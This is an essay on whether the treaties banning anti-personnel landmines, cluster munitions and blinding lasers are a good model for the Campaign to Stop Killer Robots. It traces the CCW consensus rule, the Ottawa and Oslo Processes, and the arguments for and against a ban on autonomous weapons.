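# The Ottawa landmine treaty as a model for the campaign against killer robots

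## How landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers were banned

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots", and diplomats call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Since April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has pressed for a treaty against them. Many of the people who built the coalition had helped to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They also point to a 1995 agreement that outlawed lasers designed to blind before any army had used one in battle. All of these agreements belong to humanitarian disarmament, the practice of banning or limiting weapons because of the harm they do to people rather than to keep a military balance. Governments reached these agreements by quite different routes,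 so it matters which one campaigners use as the model.

### The convention and its consensus rule

The history of each ban begins with the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty. Its main text covers general matters such as how states join and amend the rules, while its protocols contain the prohibitions, each covering one kind of weapon. In 1980 governments agreed on three protocols, covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect, landmines and booby-traps, and incendiary weapons. They added one on blinding lasers in 1995 and one on explosive remnants of war in 2003. The convention had 128 parties in March 2025, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs list *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. The forum's main attraction is that these include the United States, Russia, China and India. About every five years the parties hold a Review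 Conference, which can open negotiations on a new protocol.

The parties take decisions by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that consensus means no government formally objects. This is less than unanimity, they note, because a government can dislike parts of a text, put its reservations on record and still let the text through. Many states value the practice because they doubt that rules on security will hold without the consent of those who must obey them. But a single objection blocks a decision, and governments that quietly agree with the objector do not have to speak up.

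Consensus in the CCW is more a habit than a written rule. *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief by the political scientist Elvira Rosert, published by the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, traces this habit to 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The convention required states to adopt later protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, and they have treated the 1980 procedure as binding ever since. In 1995 the UN's legal office advised that failing to decide on a voting method had not created a rule and that the conference was free to choose another method, but the parties have never done so.

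### Landmines: from accepted weapon to outlawed weapon

Armies had laid mines since the Crimean War and the American Civil War, and by the 1980s few officials considered them disreputable. Armies used them to guard borders and defensive positions, and soldiers thought them cheap and effective. The 1980 protocol reflected that view, restricting how armies could use mines but leaving states free to make, stockpile and sell them. Like the rest of the original convention, it covered only international armed conflicts, although many of the worst minefields were in countries torn by civil war.

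The push for a ban came from refugee agencies, medical charities and human rights groups working in those countries, which found that mines were disrupting their work. In October 1992 a handful of them launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), with the American activist Jody Williams as its coordinator. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, attributed much of the campaign's success to its loose structure. The coalition had no secretariat or central office. Members met to agree on a plan of action, and each then carried out whatever suited its country and expertise. Within seven years the coalition had grown to more than 1,200 organisations in 80 countries.

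The campaign's first task was to stigmatise the mine so strongly that even states outside a treaty would avoid it. Red Cross staff and researchers from Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights gathered figures from field hospitals, which showed how many people mines were injuring and in how many countries. Survivors and photographs of amputees showed who these people were. Campaigners also pointed to the lasting effects of mines: fields that nobody dared to plough, families supporting a disabled relative for decades, and clearance bills that poor countries could not pay.

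Campaigners used this evidence to argue that mines violate the principle of distinction, a basic rule of the law of war that requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, possibly years after the fighting has ended. Campaigners compared mines to chemical and nuclear weapons, which also kill indiscriminately and escape their users' control, and argued that better rules on laying mines would never be enough.

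Governments could still reply that their armies needed landmines. Campaigners answered with studies that found mines had seldom affected the outcome of a war. The ICBL also published lists during the CCW talks, naming the governments that opposed a ban and praising those that supported one. Belgium passed the first national ban and the United States suspended exports. Each such step made the remaining defenders of mines look more isolated.

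### The Review Conference and the Ottawa Process

In 1993, France asked for a CCW Review Conference, mainly to strengthen the landmine protocol. The mine talks broke down in Vienna in the autumn of 1995 and ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996 with technical restrictions. The amended protocol outlawed anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find. It also required armies to keep mines without self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms inside fenced, marked and monitored areas. More than 40 states already wanted a total ban, but they could not get one under the consensus rule.

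Those states had begun meeting the ICBL separately during the talks. As the conference closed, Canada offered to host them later in the year, and the meeting took place in Ottawa on 3–5 October 1996. In his closing speech, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist. Maslen and Herby (1998) recall in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that the invitation surprised the governments in the room and that only about 50 states then publicly supported a worldwide ban. According to Williams, even the governments committed to a ban were horrified.

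The talks that followed, known as the Ottawa Process, took 14 months from the invitation to the signing. Austria circulated a first draft within weeks. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with ten abstentions, to urge states to pursue a ban treaty. At expert meetings in Vienna and Bonn, governments disagreed about verification. Some wanted detailed checks like those in arms control treaties, while others sided with the Red Cross, which argued that a clear prohibition mattered more and that states had largely respected earlier weapons bans without inspectors.

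In June 1997, 156 states attended a conference in Brussels, and 97 of them signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban. Only states that had backed the declaration could vote at the final negotiations in Oslo that September. The other states present were observers, alongside the ICBL, the Red Cross and the UN. Where consensus proved impossible, two thirds of the voting states could decide. A government that rejected the aim of a ban could therefore no longer veto its terms.

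The United States joined the talks late, as a full participant. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, reported from Oslo that it wanted to keep using mines in Korea, to exempt an air-dropped anti-tank system that included anti-personnel mines, and to have a right to leave the treaty if attacked, or else a long deferral with much the same effect. Australia, Germany and Spain were ready to accept some of these demands, but the African states were not. They made up about a third of the participants, several of them were among the most heavily mined countries in the world, and together they could deny the American proposals a two-thirds majority. The United States was going to lose the vote and withdrew from the talks before it was held.

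The delegates never held a vote. The South African chairman, Jacob Selebi, steered the text towards the majority view, and the possibility of a vote stopped a minority from holding out. Some of those involved worried about the consequences, and one senior source told Velin that the loose provisions on definition and verification had cut off Russia, China and India. Other delegates thought that China and Russia would refuse any unambiguous ban in the foreseeable future, so concessions to Washington would have weakened the treaty without bringing in either country.

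The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits member states from using, developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines under any circumstances, or helping anyone else to do so. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined ground within ten, with extensions for badly affected countries. Those able to help must assist with clearance and the care of survivors. Members may keep a small number of mines for training deminers. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal, even when fitted with devices that set them off if someone tampers with them. The treaty does not require routine inspections, but members report on their stocks and minefields to the UN and can ask one another to clear up doubts.

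Negotiators disagreed over the reasoning in the preamble. Austria's first draft described mines as inherently indiscriminate and excessively injurious, but negotiators dropped the phrase because it implied that every past user had broken the law. Britain and the United States then tried to keep the principle of distinction out of the preamble, but failed. The final text bases the ban on both that principle and the rule against unnecessary suffering.

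In December 1997, 121 governments signed the Ottawa treaty. The United States, Russia, China and India did not, and five European members have since left. In a speech at the ceremony, published as the Government of Canada's *Treaty-Signing Conference for the Global Ban on Anti-Personnel Landmines* (1997), Prime Minister Jean Chrétien called the treaty "open to all" but "hostage to none". He also claimed that many absent governments had newly committed to ending production or exports, which is the effect stigmatisation is meant to have.

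It is hard to say how much of this the campaign achieved by itself. Maslen and Herby, who were both in the Red Cross delegation in Oslo, also credit Selebi's chairmanship and the press attention that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. She was the best-known supporter of a ban and died the day before the conference opened. Williams argued that the ban needed both public pressure, without which governments would not have acted, and governments willing to break with normal diplomatic procedure.

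### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode and lie in the ground until somebody disturbs them, so campaigners presented cluster munitions as effectively landmines. The 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war dealt only with what such weapons leave behind. IFSH judges it fairly weak because it made the contaminated country responsible for clearance, rather than whoever had fired the munitions.

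Israel's heavy use of cluster munitions in southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006 made regulating them an urgent question. At the CCW Review Conference that November, supporters of new rules could not get consensus to negotiate a protocol on the weapon. Twenty-five states responded with a declaration calling for an agreement on cluster munitions, and Norway announced that it would host talks outside the convention. Ebo and Prizeman trace this initiative, the Oslo Process, to the delays in the CCW.

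The process that banned cluster munitions followed the Ottawa pattern closely. In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. Regional conferences widened support, and the rules again allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. Negotiators adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008, and 94 states signed it in Oslo that December. The convention bans use, production, stockpiling and transfer, and obliges members to destroy stocks, clear contaminated land and assist victims. The United States, Russia and China did not join this treaty either.

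### Blinding lasers

The laser ban came first and is the only one of the three that states negotiated inside the CCW. Armies had used lasers since the 1960s to measure distances and guide weapons. A beam of similar power, aimed at a face, can destroy the retina in a fraction of a second. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. According to Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), a few interested states opposed the idea, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction.

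The Red Cross then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, bringing in eye specialists, psychiatrists, weapons engineers and lawyers. The principle of distinction did little to support a ban, since a soldier can aim a laser precisely. The case for a ban had to rest on the rule against unnecessary suffering, which protects combatants from injuries beyond what is needed to put them out of action. Many officials found it hard to accept any limit on the harm done to enemy soldiers in combat, and opponents kept asking whether it was not better to be blinded than killed.

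Peters (1996), who attended the negotiations for Human Rights Watch, replies in *Blinding Laser Weapons* that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they wound, and that half of wounded soldiers are back on duty within fifty days. A soldier with a burnt retina never returns to duty, and no prosthesis can replace the eye. Lasers would therefore often permanently blind soldiers who would have recovered from a conventional wound.

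By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the American delegation opposed one outright. The United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons, and its army lawyers considered blinding an enemy soldier lawful. That spring, a Chinese company offered a portable laser at an arms fair, advertising its power to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of an enemy, so the Pentagon had to think of its own troops as targets. In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, who found that few senior officers wanted the weapon. On 31 August the army signed a $16.8 million contract for rifle-mounted lasers. The next day Perry announced that the United States would renounce lasers designed to blind and support a ban, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme five weeks later.

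At the Review Conference in Vienna, a small group of states settled the most disputed wording among themselves, and the parties adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. It bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. Germany, France and others had wanted to outlaw deliberate blinding as such. Britain and the United States refused because they feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder could be charged with war crimes. States must therefore take "all feasible precautions" against blinding, but the ban does not cover blinding as a side effect of legitimate laser use, including the use of lasers against optical equipment. Peters objects that a beam aimed at a pair of binoculars passes through to the eye behind them. A proposed ban on production also failed because several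 governments said it would require intrusive inspections.

These limits help to explain why consensus held. Armies could keep every laser they relied on, and none had fielded the banned weapon in numbers. The United States had sent two prototypes to the Gulf War in 1991, but according to Human Rights Watch nobody used them there. The protocol is therefore a pre-emptive ban, meaning one adopted before the weapon has come into use. Doswald-Beck counts it as the first since governments outlawed exploding bullets in 1868. Opponents of autonomous weapons cite the protocol because it was pre-emptive.

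| | Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Cluster munitions (2008) | Blinding lasers (1995) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in use? | Yes, worldwide | Yes | No, though prototypes existed |
| Forum | Ottawa Process, outside the CCW | Oslo Process, outside the CCW | CCW, by consensus |
| Main legal principle | Distinction between civilians and combatants | Distinction between civilians and combatants | No unnecessary suffering for combatants |
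| Major powers | US, Russia, China and India stayed out | US, Russia, China and India stayed out | US, Russia, China and India joined |

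## The case for following the landmine example

When the Nobel Committee awarded the 1997 Peace Prize to Jody Williams and the ICBL, it described their work as a possible "model for similar processes in the future". Williams took up that idea in her 1999 essay, arguing that other campaigns could learn from the ICBL. Most of her reasons concerned the way campaigners and governments had worked together and had little to do with mines.

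Part of her explanation was timing. During the Cold War, two superpowers dominated diplomacy, and the danger of nuclear war drew attention away from other questions about weapons. After it ended, humanitarian groups began to ask which weapons had done civilians the most harm, and smaller governments had more freedom to respond. The groups in the ICBL spoke with authority because they worked in mined countries, and they shared news so quickly that the coalition often heard of developments before governments did. Williams rejected the popular belief that email had built the movement. Members relied mainly on fax and telephone in the early years and did not fully switch to email until well into 1996. She thought travel and knowing people personally, including officials, had mattered at least as much.

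Williams also stressed that small and medium-sized states had resisted American pressure in Oslo and ended up with a stronger treaty than the original draft. She wrote that consensus would have "inevitably resulted in a gutted treaty". She was assessing her own campaign. Later activists could not recreate the end of the Cold War, but they could copy the coalition and its alliance with willing governments.

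### The founding of the Campaign

The first calls for limits on autonomous weapons came from academics. In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University, began urging states to agree on a code of conduct, and in 2009 he and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. As Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) recount in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross at first thought the subject too close to science fiction. Many diplomats had reacted the same way to blinding lasers in 1986.

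In March 2012, Article 36, a British group set up by two veterans of the cluster munitions campaign, became the first non-governmental organisation to call publicly for a ban. That autumn, seven organisations met in New York and agreed to form a coalition. In November, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which also called for a ban. The Campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013, with a human-shaped robot handing out bumper stickers in Parliament Square.

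The Nobel Women's Initiative, a group of women laureates led by Williams, was one of the Campaign's founding organisations. Williams commented extensively on the draft of *Losing Humanity* and, according to the Campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, coined the term "killer robots". Wareham had helped Williams to coordinate the ICBL in 1996 and 1997 and had then worked on cluster munitions and small arms. Stephen Goose, who edited *Losing Humanity* as head of Human Rights Watch's arms division, is Williams's husband. A photograph from Oslo in September 1997 shows the three of them working on their response to the draft landmine treaty. Wareham told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that the campaign against mines was the "backbone" of all the work that followed.

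The organisations overlapped as much as the people. Seven of the eight organisations on the Campaign's first steering committee had worked closely with the ICBL or had leaders who had. They gave the Campaign the same form as the ICBL, an alliance of independent groups with a common goal. The coalition had 54 members in its early years, according to the Nobel Women's Initiative's *Meet Jody Williams, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, and now has more than 300, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*.

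The founders also adopted the landmine campaign's message and demand. They argued that machines without human judgment could not obey the rules that protect civilians in war, and they called for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Sharkey's committee had asked for regulation instead. Wareham explained why Human Rights Watch preferred a ban: "We don't do arms control." Arms control meant controlling weapons, she said, whereas her organisation did humanitarian disarmament.

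Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen use this history to explain how activists choose which weapons to oppose. They compared six campaigns, from landmines to killer robots, by interviewing campaigners, tracing their careers and mapping the links between organisations' websites. The same small group of specialists repeatedly held leading positions, often after moving from one organisation to another. They found that these specialists often had more influence than their employers, whereas other political scientists had argued that a few powerful organisations decide which causes receive attention. When one campaign wound down, the specialists looked for another weapon they could oppose with the same knowledge, contacts and arguments. Organisations also had a reason to join a campaign early, since the first to join could decide how it would present its cause.

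Human Rights Watch's timing fits this account. Wareham recalled that an internal memo on autonomous weapons had been circulating since October 2011 "with no particular urgency", and the organisation began work on its report soon after Article 36 went public. Article 36 may have prompted the move, but the timing cannot show whether it did so through rivalry or through its arguments. The campaigners may still have picked the right weapon, since experienced people may recognise a danger sooner than others. The study shows that they had a ready-made strategy and good reasons to reuse it, whether or not it suited the new problem.

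Reusing it also had drawbacks. Laura Boillot, who had directed the cluster munitions campaign, told the researchers that running three weapons campaigns at once had left too little money and attention for each. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom was the Campaign's best-connected member, but in 2017 its disarmament website mentioned killer robots 28 times and "nuclear ban negotiations" 228 times.

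### Williams's appeals for a treaty

Only seven months after the new coalition's launch, the parties to the CCW agreed to hold informal talks. At the first of these, in May 2014, Williams delivered a joint statement by more than 20 Nobel Peace laureates. Stop Killer Robots' *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014) lists the signatories, who included Desmond Tutu, F.W. de Klerk and the ICBL. They feared that autonomous weapons would set off an arms race, make it easier to go to war and shift more of the harm onto civilians. Writing in *Foreign Policy* the following month, Williams credited the landmine and cluster munition campaigns with winning activists a greater role in disarmament talks. She also complained that the organisers had invited no women to speak on the expert panels.

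The talks went on for years without leading to negotiations, and the Campaign still had no government willing to do what Canada had done in 1996. In Berlin in March 2019, Williams urged Germany to take the lead, telling journalists, "You cannot lead from the rear." Reuters reported that she and other activists expected fully autonomous weapons to be ready for deployment in as little as three or four years. The UN and the Red Cross renewed a joint appeal for bans and restrictions in August 2026, but Fortune (2026) noted that neither organization had yet confirmed any use on the battlefield.

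In October 2019 Williams told a news conference at the UN in New York that such weapons "are crossing a moral and ethical Rubicon", according to the Associated Press' *Nobel laureate Jody Williams campaigns against killer robots* (2019). The United Nations' *UN / Killer Robots* (2019) records Wareham's more tactical argument that most governments investing in the technology should have no objection to a treaty, because they denied any plan to build killer robots.

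Williams set out her strategy more fully in *Killer Robots*, an article for the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*. States developing these weapons, among them the United States, Russia and Israel, argued that nobody could ban a weapon without first defining it and that better technology would answer the objections. Williams regarded both arguments as diversions. She saw the consensus rule as the main obstacle and predicted that states would negotiate the treaty outside the UN unless the CCW "dramatically changes course". In the meantime, states could declare moratoriums and pass national bans, as some had done before the earlier treaties.

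In its *Campaigner's Kit* (2019), Stop Killer Robots told its members that they did not need every major power to sign a treaty, citing earlier treaties that had reduced suffering without all of those signatures. Human Rights Watch examined the choice of forum at length in 2022.

By 2025 Williams had to defend the original treaty. She and the ICBL prepared a statement opposing withdrawals, and the Nobel Women's Initiative listed the Dalai Lama and several former presidents among the statement's endorsers. Human Rights Watch (2025) attributed the five European withdrawals to an uncertain security environment and pointed to Russia's use of mines. The withdrawals weaken the case for the landmine model because these governments had accepted the ban and then changed their minds when they felt threatened.

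### How far a mine resembles an autonomous weapon

The comparison between the weapons starts with the mine's fuse, which the victim's weight sets off without anyone deciding at that moment whether that person should die. An autonomous weapon has far more elaborate sensors and software, but it too attacks without a further human decision.

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) supports the comparison between landmines and killer robots by citing the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, a device "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The treaty does not cover command-detonated mines, which a soldier sets off by remote control after seeing who is there, even though they may contain the same explosive. Human Rights Watch concludes that whether a mine is lawful under the treaty depends on human control. It sees a similar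 concern behind the bans on biological and chemical weapons, which the wind can carry in unintended directions.

This is an interpretation, because none of these treaties uses the word "control" for this purpose, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges. The Mine Ban Treaty also leaves anti-vehicle mines legal, although a passing vehicle can set them off without any human decision. Its negotiators therefore outlawed a weapon that had already injured civilians on a very large scale, rather than every weapon that fires by itself.

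Autonomous weapons had no such record when the Campaign began. The Nation's *UN Takes on Disarmament's Next Frontier* observed that armies had scattered millions of mines around the world, while robotic weapons were still largely in development. The landmine campaign had built its case on evidence from victims, but Boillot told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that "we can't do that with killer robots because these weapons haven't been used".

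A mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, and a better fuse is unlikely to change that. Nobody yet knows whether an autonomous weapon could learn to make the distinction, but some people in the humanitarian field think it might. Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, suggested in 2011 that autonomous weapons might cause fewer civilian casualties than conventional ones.

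The political support was different too. By November 2018, 28 countries had called for a ban, and 26 of them had ties to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen found that many of these governments worried less about civilians than about falling further behind richer countries' armies. Norway, which had led the cluster munitions talks, stood aside.

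### The argument from blinding lasers

Campaigners had no victims to point to, so they needed an example of states banning a weapon in advance. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a November 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, presents the blinding laser protocol as that example. It bases this argument on five concerns that critics had raised about both blinding lasers and killer robots.

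One argument involves the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war that dates from the Hague Convention of 1899. Under the clause, people not covered by a treaty rule are still protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about its force. Some believe that a weapon can be unlawful simply because it offends humanity or public conscience, while others use these ideas only to interpret existing rules.

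Human Rights Watch argues that on either view states should apply the Martens clause to new weapons, which often appear before there is any law about them. In 1991 the Red Cross lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck invoked it against blinding lasers, and the European Parliament later did the same. The objection to lasers was the cruelty of the injury, whereas the objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine without compassion would decide whom to kill. The laser talks show that the clause can help persuade governments, but not that it makes a weapon illegal.

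Danger to civilians is another shared concern, although the parallel is looser. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could recognise fighters who blend in with the population or judge proportionality, which requires weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Several governments mentioned civilians during the laser negotiations, but the main case against lasers concerned the suffering of soldiers.

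Autonomous weapons and blinding lasers have more in common in their risk of proliferation. In July 2015 more than 3,000 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics warned in an open letter that autonomous weapons would need no rare materials and would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Twenty years earlier the Red Cross had said a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. According to a report on its 1991 expert meeting, rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch believes this prospect helped convince armies they would be safer if nobody had the weapon. The Pentagon's change of policy after a Chinese company offered a blinding laser fits that explanation.

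Human Rights Watch also uses the talks on blinding lasers to answer governments that consider existing law sufficient. In 1995 India wanted a protocol because it thought these weapons were already illegal. Argentina wanted one because it thought no law covered them. Sweden agreed with India about the law but said a general principle was not enough to settle doubts about a particular weapon. These governments could support the same ban without resolving their legal disagreement.

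The last concern is that a ban might hold back useful technology. The laser protocol did not restrict rangefinders or guidance systems, and eye surgeons now use lasers routinely. Human Rights Watch says that a ban on autonomous weapons would likewise not affect self-driving cars or remotely piloted drones. The ban would restrict research only if the technology had no other use or its developers explicitly intended it for such weapons.

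In the memorandum, Human Rights Watch also acknowledges that autonomous weapons are a broad class, not a single type of weapon like blinding lasers. They might also transform warfare, which lasers would not have done, and could start an arms race in the process. Human Rights Watch concludes that these differences make a ban more urgent. They may also make it harder to obtain, because governments give up more when they renounce a weapon that could change the course of wars. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof rejects the laser precedent. Human Rights Watch had asked states to open negotiations in December 2016 and finish within two years, but in 2020 it was still asking them to begin.

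### From a total ban to a mixed treaty

In April 2018 Wareham told a CCW meeting that the coalition wanted to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch 2018). By October 2019 the Campaign was asking for a different kind of treaty. In a statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that month, it called for a treaty covering all weapons that use sensors to select and attack targets (Human Rights Watch 2019). The treaty would ban those that did not allow meaningful human control over the selection and attack, and regulate the rest.

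In *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic looked for a precedent for each part of the proposed treaty. The treaty opens with a general duty to "maintain meaningful human control over the use of force". Its structure comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which states the principle of distinction in one article and sets out in later ones what armies must do to respect it. Human Rights Watch similarly breaks control down into specific requirements. Operators must understand the weapon and its surroundings and have time to think. The weapon should behave predictably, allow a person to intervene, and be limited in where and how long it operates and what it may attack.

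The proposed prohibitions follow the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which cover development and production as well as use and apply "under any circumstances". Human Rights Watch wants the same wording because police forces might use autonomous weapons in peacetime. One prohibition would cover weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, for example because machine learning makes their effects unpredictable. Another would cover weapons that identify people as targets from data such as weight, heat or sound. Anti-personnel mines do this crudely by reacting to the weight of a footstep.

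The precedent for the second prohibition is weaker. Human Rights Watch argues that killing people on the basis of such data violates their dignity, and notes that the Convention on Cluster Munitions recognises the dignity of victims. But that convention deals with how states should help people after an attack, and Human Rights Watch acknowledges that its own proposal deals with the decision to attack.

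For weapons that remain legal, the proposed treaty would impose positive obligations, requiring states to take steps to keep people in control. Additional Protocol I is again a model, since it requires attackers to verify their targets and, where possible, to warn civilians. The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty is another. It requires a government to assess the risk that someone will use the weapons to commit serious abuses before it approves an export, and to refuse if that risk is overriding.

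The new demand attracted wider support than the old one. A decade after the launch, 86 states backed a treaty combining prohibitions and regulations, according to the International Human Rights Clinic. The new demand also moved the Campaign somewhat away from the landmine example and closer to what Sharkey's committee had originally wanted. The ICBL had insisted that better rules on laying mines would never be enough. The Campaign now accepts that some weapons able to select and attack targets can remain in use under strict rules, much as the Mine Ban Treaty left command-detonated mines legal. But as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen had pointed out, regulation draws campaigners into technical arguments about degrees of autonomy, which a simple ban had allowed them to avoid.

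The humanitarian message has changed much less. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (12 November 2026), published days before the CCW Review Conference, Human Rights Watch warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

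## The case that autonomous weapons are too different

Some critics of the landmine comparison doubt that governments will ever ban autonomous weapons, because these differ too much from the weapons they have banned before. Others want a treaty as much as the Campaign does, but think the Campaign has copied a strategy that suits mines better than software.

### Three differences from landmines

In *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, the political scientists Horowitz and Macdonald (2017) asked whether the Campaign could repeat the ICBL's success. They were writing days before government experts held their first formal CCW meeting on autonomous weapons. They found the two coalitions similar in their leaders, use of the press and legal arguments, but expected a ban to be much harder to win because governments had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was, nobody could point to any victims, and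 the weapons might prove very useful in war.

Skeptics of the landmine model thought military value was potentially the most important difference between mines and autonomous weapons. By the 1990s armies had newer ways to protect a border or slow an advance, so most of them lost little by giving up mines. Autonomous weapons might shoot down swarms of missiles, react faster than any crew in air and naval combat, and keep fighting when radio links fail. A government that renounced them would also have to worry about rivals that had not.

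Armies once defended mines in similar terms, until campaigners answered them with studies of past wars. Those studies could draw on more than a century of fighting, but nobody can yet write the equivalent for autonomous weapons, and a government that is unsure how useful a weapon is has a reason to keep it. In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), the legal scholar Sean Watts gave this uncertainty as his main reason for thinking states were unlikely to agree on a meaningful treaty in the near future.

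Horowitz and Macdonald argued that, without victims, campaigners had no casualties with which to shame governments and no proof for the legal argument that the weapons could not spare civilians. An accurate autonomous weapon might even kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, because a machine does not tire or take revenge.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICBL could say plainly what it wanted to outlaw. According to Horowitz and Macdonald, governments agreed to ban mines before settling the definition. The two writers doubted that this order could work for autonomous weapons, because the possible category is so broad. It could include some guided missiles, which arguably choose their own targets after launch. The British government, by contrast, reserved the term for systems with advanced cognitive abilities.

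The Harpy, an Israeli drone, shows how much depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon. It circles for hours over an area chosen by its operators until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives onto the source. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, but Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, exclude it because it hunts radars rather than people and follows a preset script. They would reserve the term for weapons that use artificial intelligence to select and attack people.

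Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, defines autonomous weapons broadly and concludes that armies already own them and use them lawfully. Her examples include Aegis, a missile defence system on the warships of the United States, Japan, South Korea and other countries. In her view, a commander can take responsibility for such a weapon when it operates for a short time in a known setting, but not when it is sent on a long mission into unknown territory. She therefore thinks that using present-day systems for such missions would be illegal. She sees this as a reason to regulate how armies use autonomous weapons rather than ban them all.

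Campaigners therefore face a dilemma. A broad ban would take away defences that navies rely on, while a narrow one might cover hardly any weapon that exists. The requirement of meaningful human control is meant to avoid this dilemma by regulating what people do instead of what the machine is. Horowitz and Macdonald objected that it only shifts the dispute to what counts as "meaningful". Pilots, for example, often bomb targets that others have identified and that they never see themselves, and it is not obvious how much control the pilots have.

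A law can be useful even if its terms are vague, as with proportionality, which armies apply every day. Vagueness is a bigger problem for stigmatisation, because campaigners cannot easily shame a government for owning a weapon if people disagree about whether it belongs to the forbidden class.

### Testing the conditions for a successful ban

Crootof studied past attempts to ban weapons, from crossbows to cluster munitions, and identified eight traits that seemed to make success more likely. Watts had found seven in a similar study. In November 2015, Crootof combined the two lists into twelve conditions in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, a reply to Human Rights Watch's memorandum on blinding lasers.

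A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is ineffective, if armies can achieve much the same by other means, if its effects are familiar, if states have already regulated it or something like it, if it is unlikely to disrupt armies or societies, and if no army has yet adopted it. It also helps if the weapon causes needless suffering, cannot distinguish between targets, or is notorious enough to bring campaigners together. The remaining conditions are that enough states are committed to the ban, that it is clear and narrow, and that others can tell when someone breaks it.

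Crootof's reply applied the list of twelve factors to lasers and autonomous weapons. She found that only one factor, the engagement of civil society, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The others were irrelevant, inconclusive or pointed to failure. Applying the list to landmines also tests how well it predicts a ban, since governments did ban them.

| Condition | Anti-personnel mines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
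|---|---|---|---|
| Armies have other means | Largely, by the 1990s, though the US disagreed about Korea | Yes, including lasers that dazzle temporarily | Not where reactions must be faster than a human's |
| No army has adopted it | No, armies used mines worldwide | Yes | No, on a broad definition |
| It cannot distinguish between targets | Yes, though the US exempted mines that switch themselves off | No, a soldier can aim it | Depends on the weapon and the setting |
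| The ban is clear and narrow | Yes, it leaves anti-vehicle mines legal | Yes, it covers only lasers designed to blind | No agreed boundary |
| Others can detect violations | Usually, from the mines themselves and the wounds | Often, from the injury to the eye | Rarely, because autonomy lies in the software |

The table supports Crootof's main point about lasers, that governments knew exactly what they were giving up and that it was not much. The protocol allows dazzling lasers, which American troops in Iraq later used to stop drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints.

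Mines fit the list less well. They were in service all over the world when governments outlawed them, so a weapon can fail an important condition and still be banned. Crootof acknowledges this difficulty, calling the Mine Ban Treaty a possible exception to the rule that states keep weapons that work, since the United States promised in 2014 to stop producing and acquiring the banned mines while still arguing that they had military value. Chemical weapons are another exception. Crootof does not say how much weight each condition should carry, so the list cannot be used to make a forecast.

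She defines success more strictly than the Campaign does, requiring a ban to be both adopted and effective. She doubts that a treaty succeeds if the states that make or use the weapon stay outside it. Campaigners expect a treaty to influence those states anyway. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva answered sceptics by arguing that history suggests a ban on autonomous weapons would have some effect, and it cited the stigma that treaties create.

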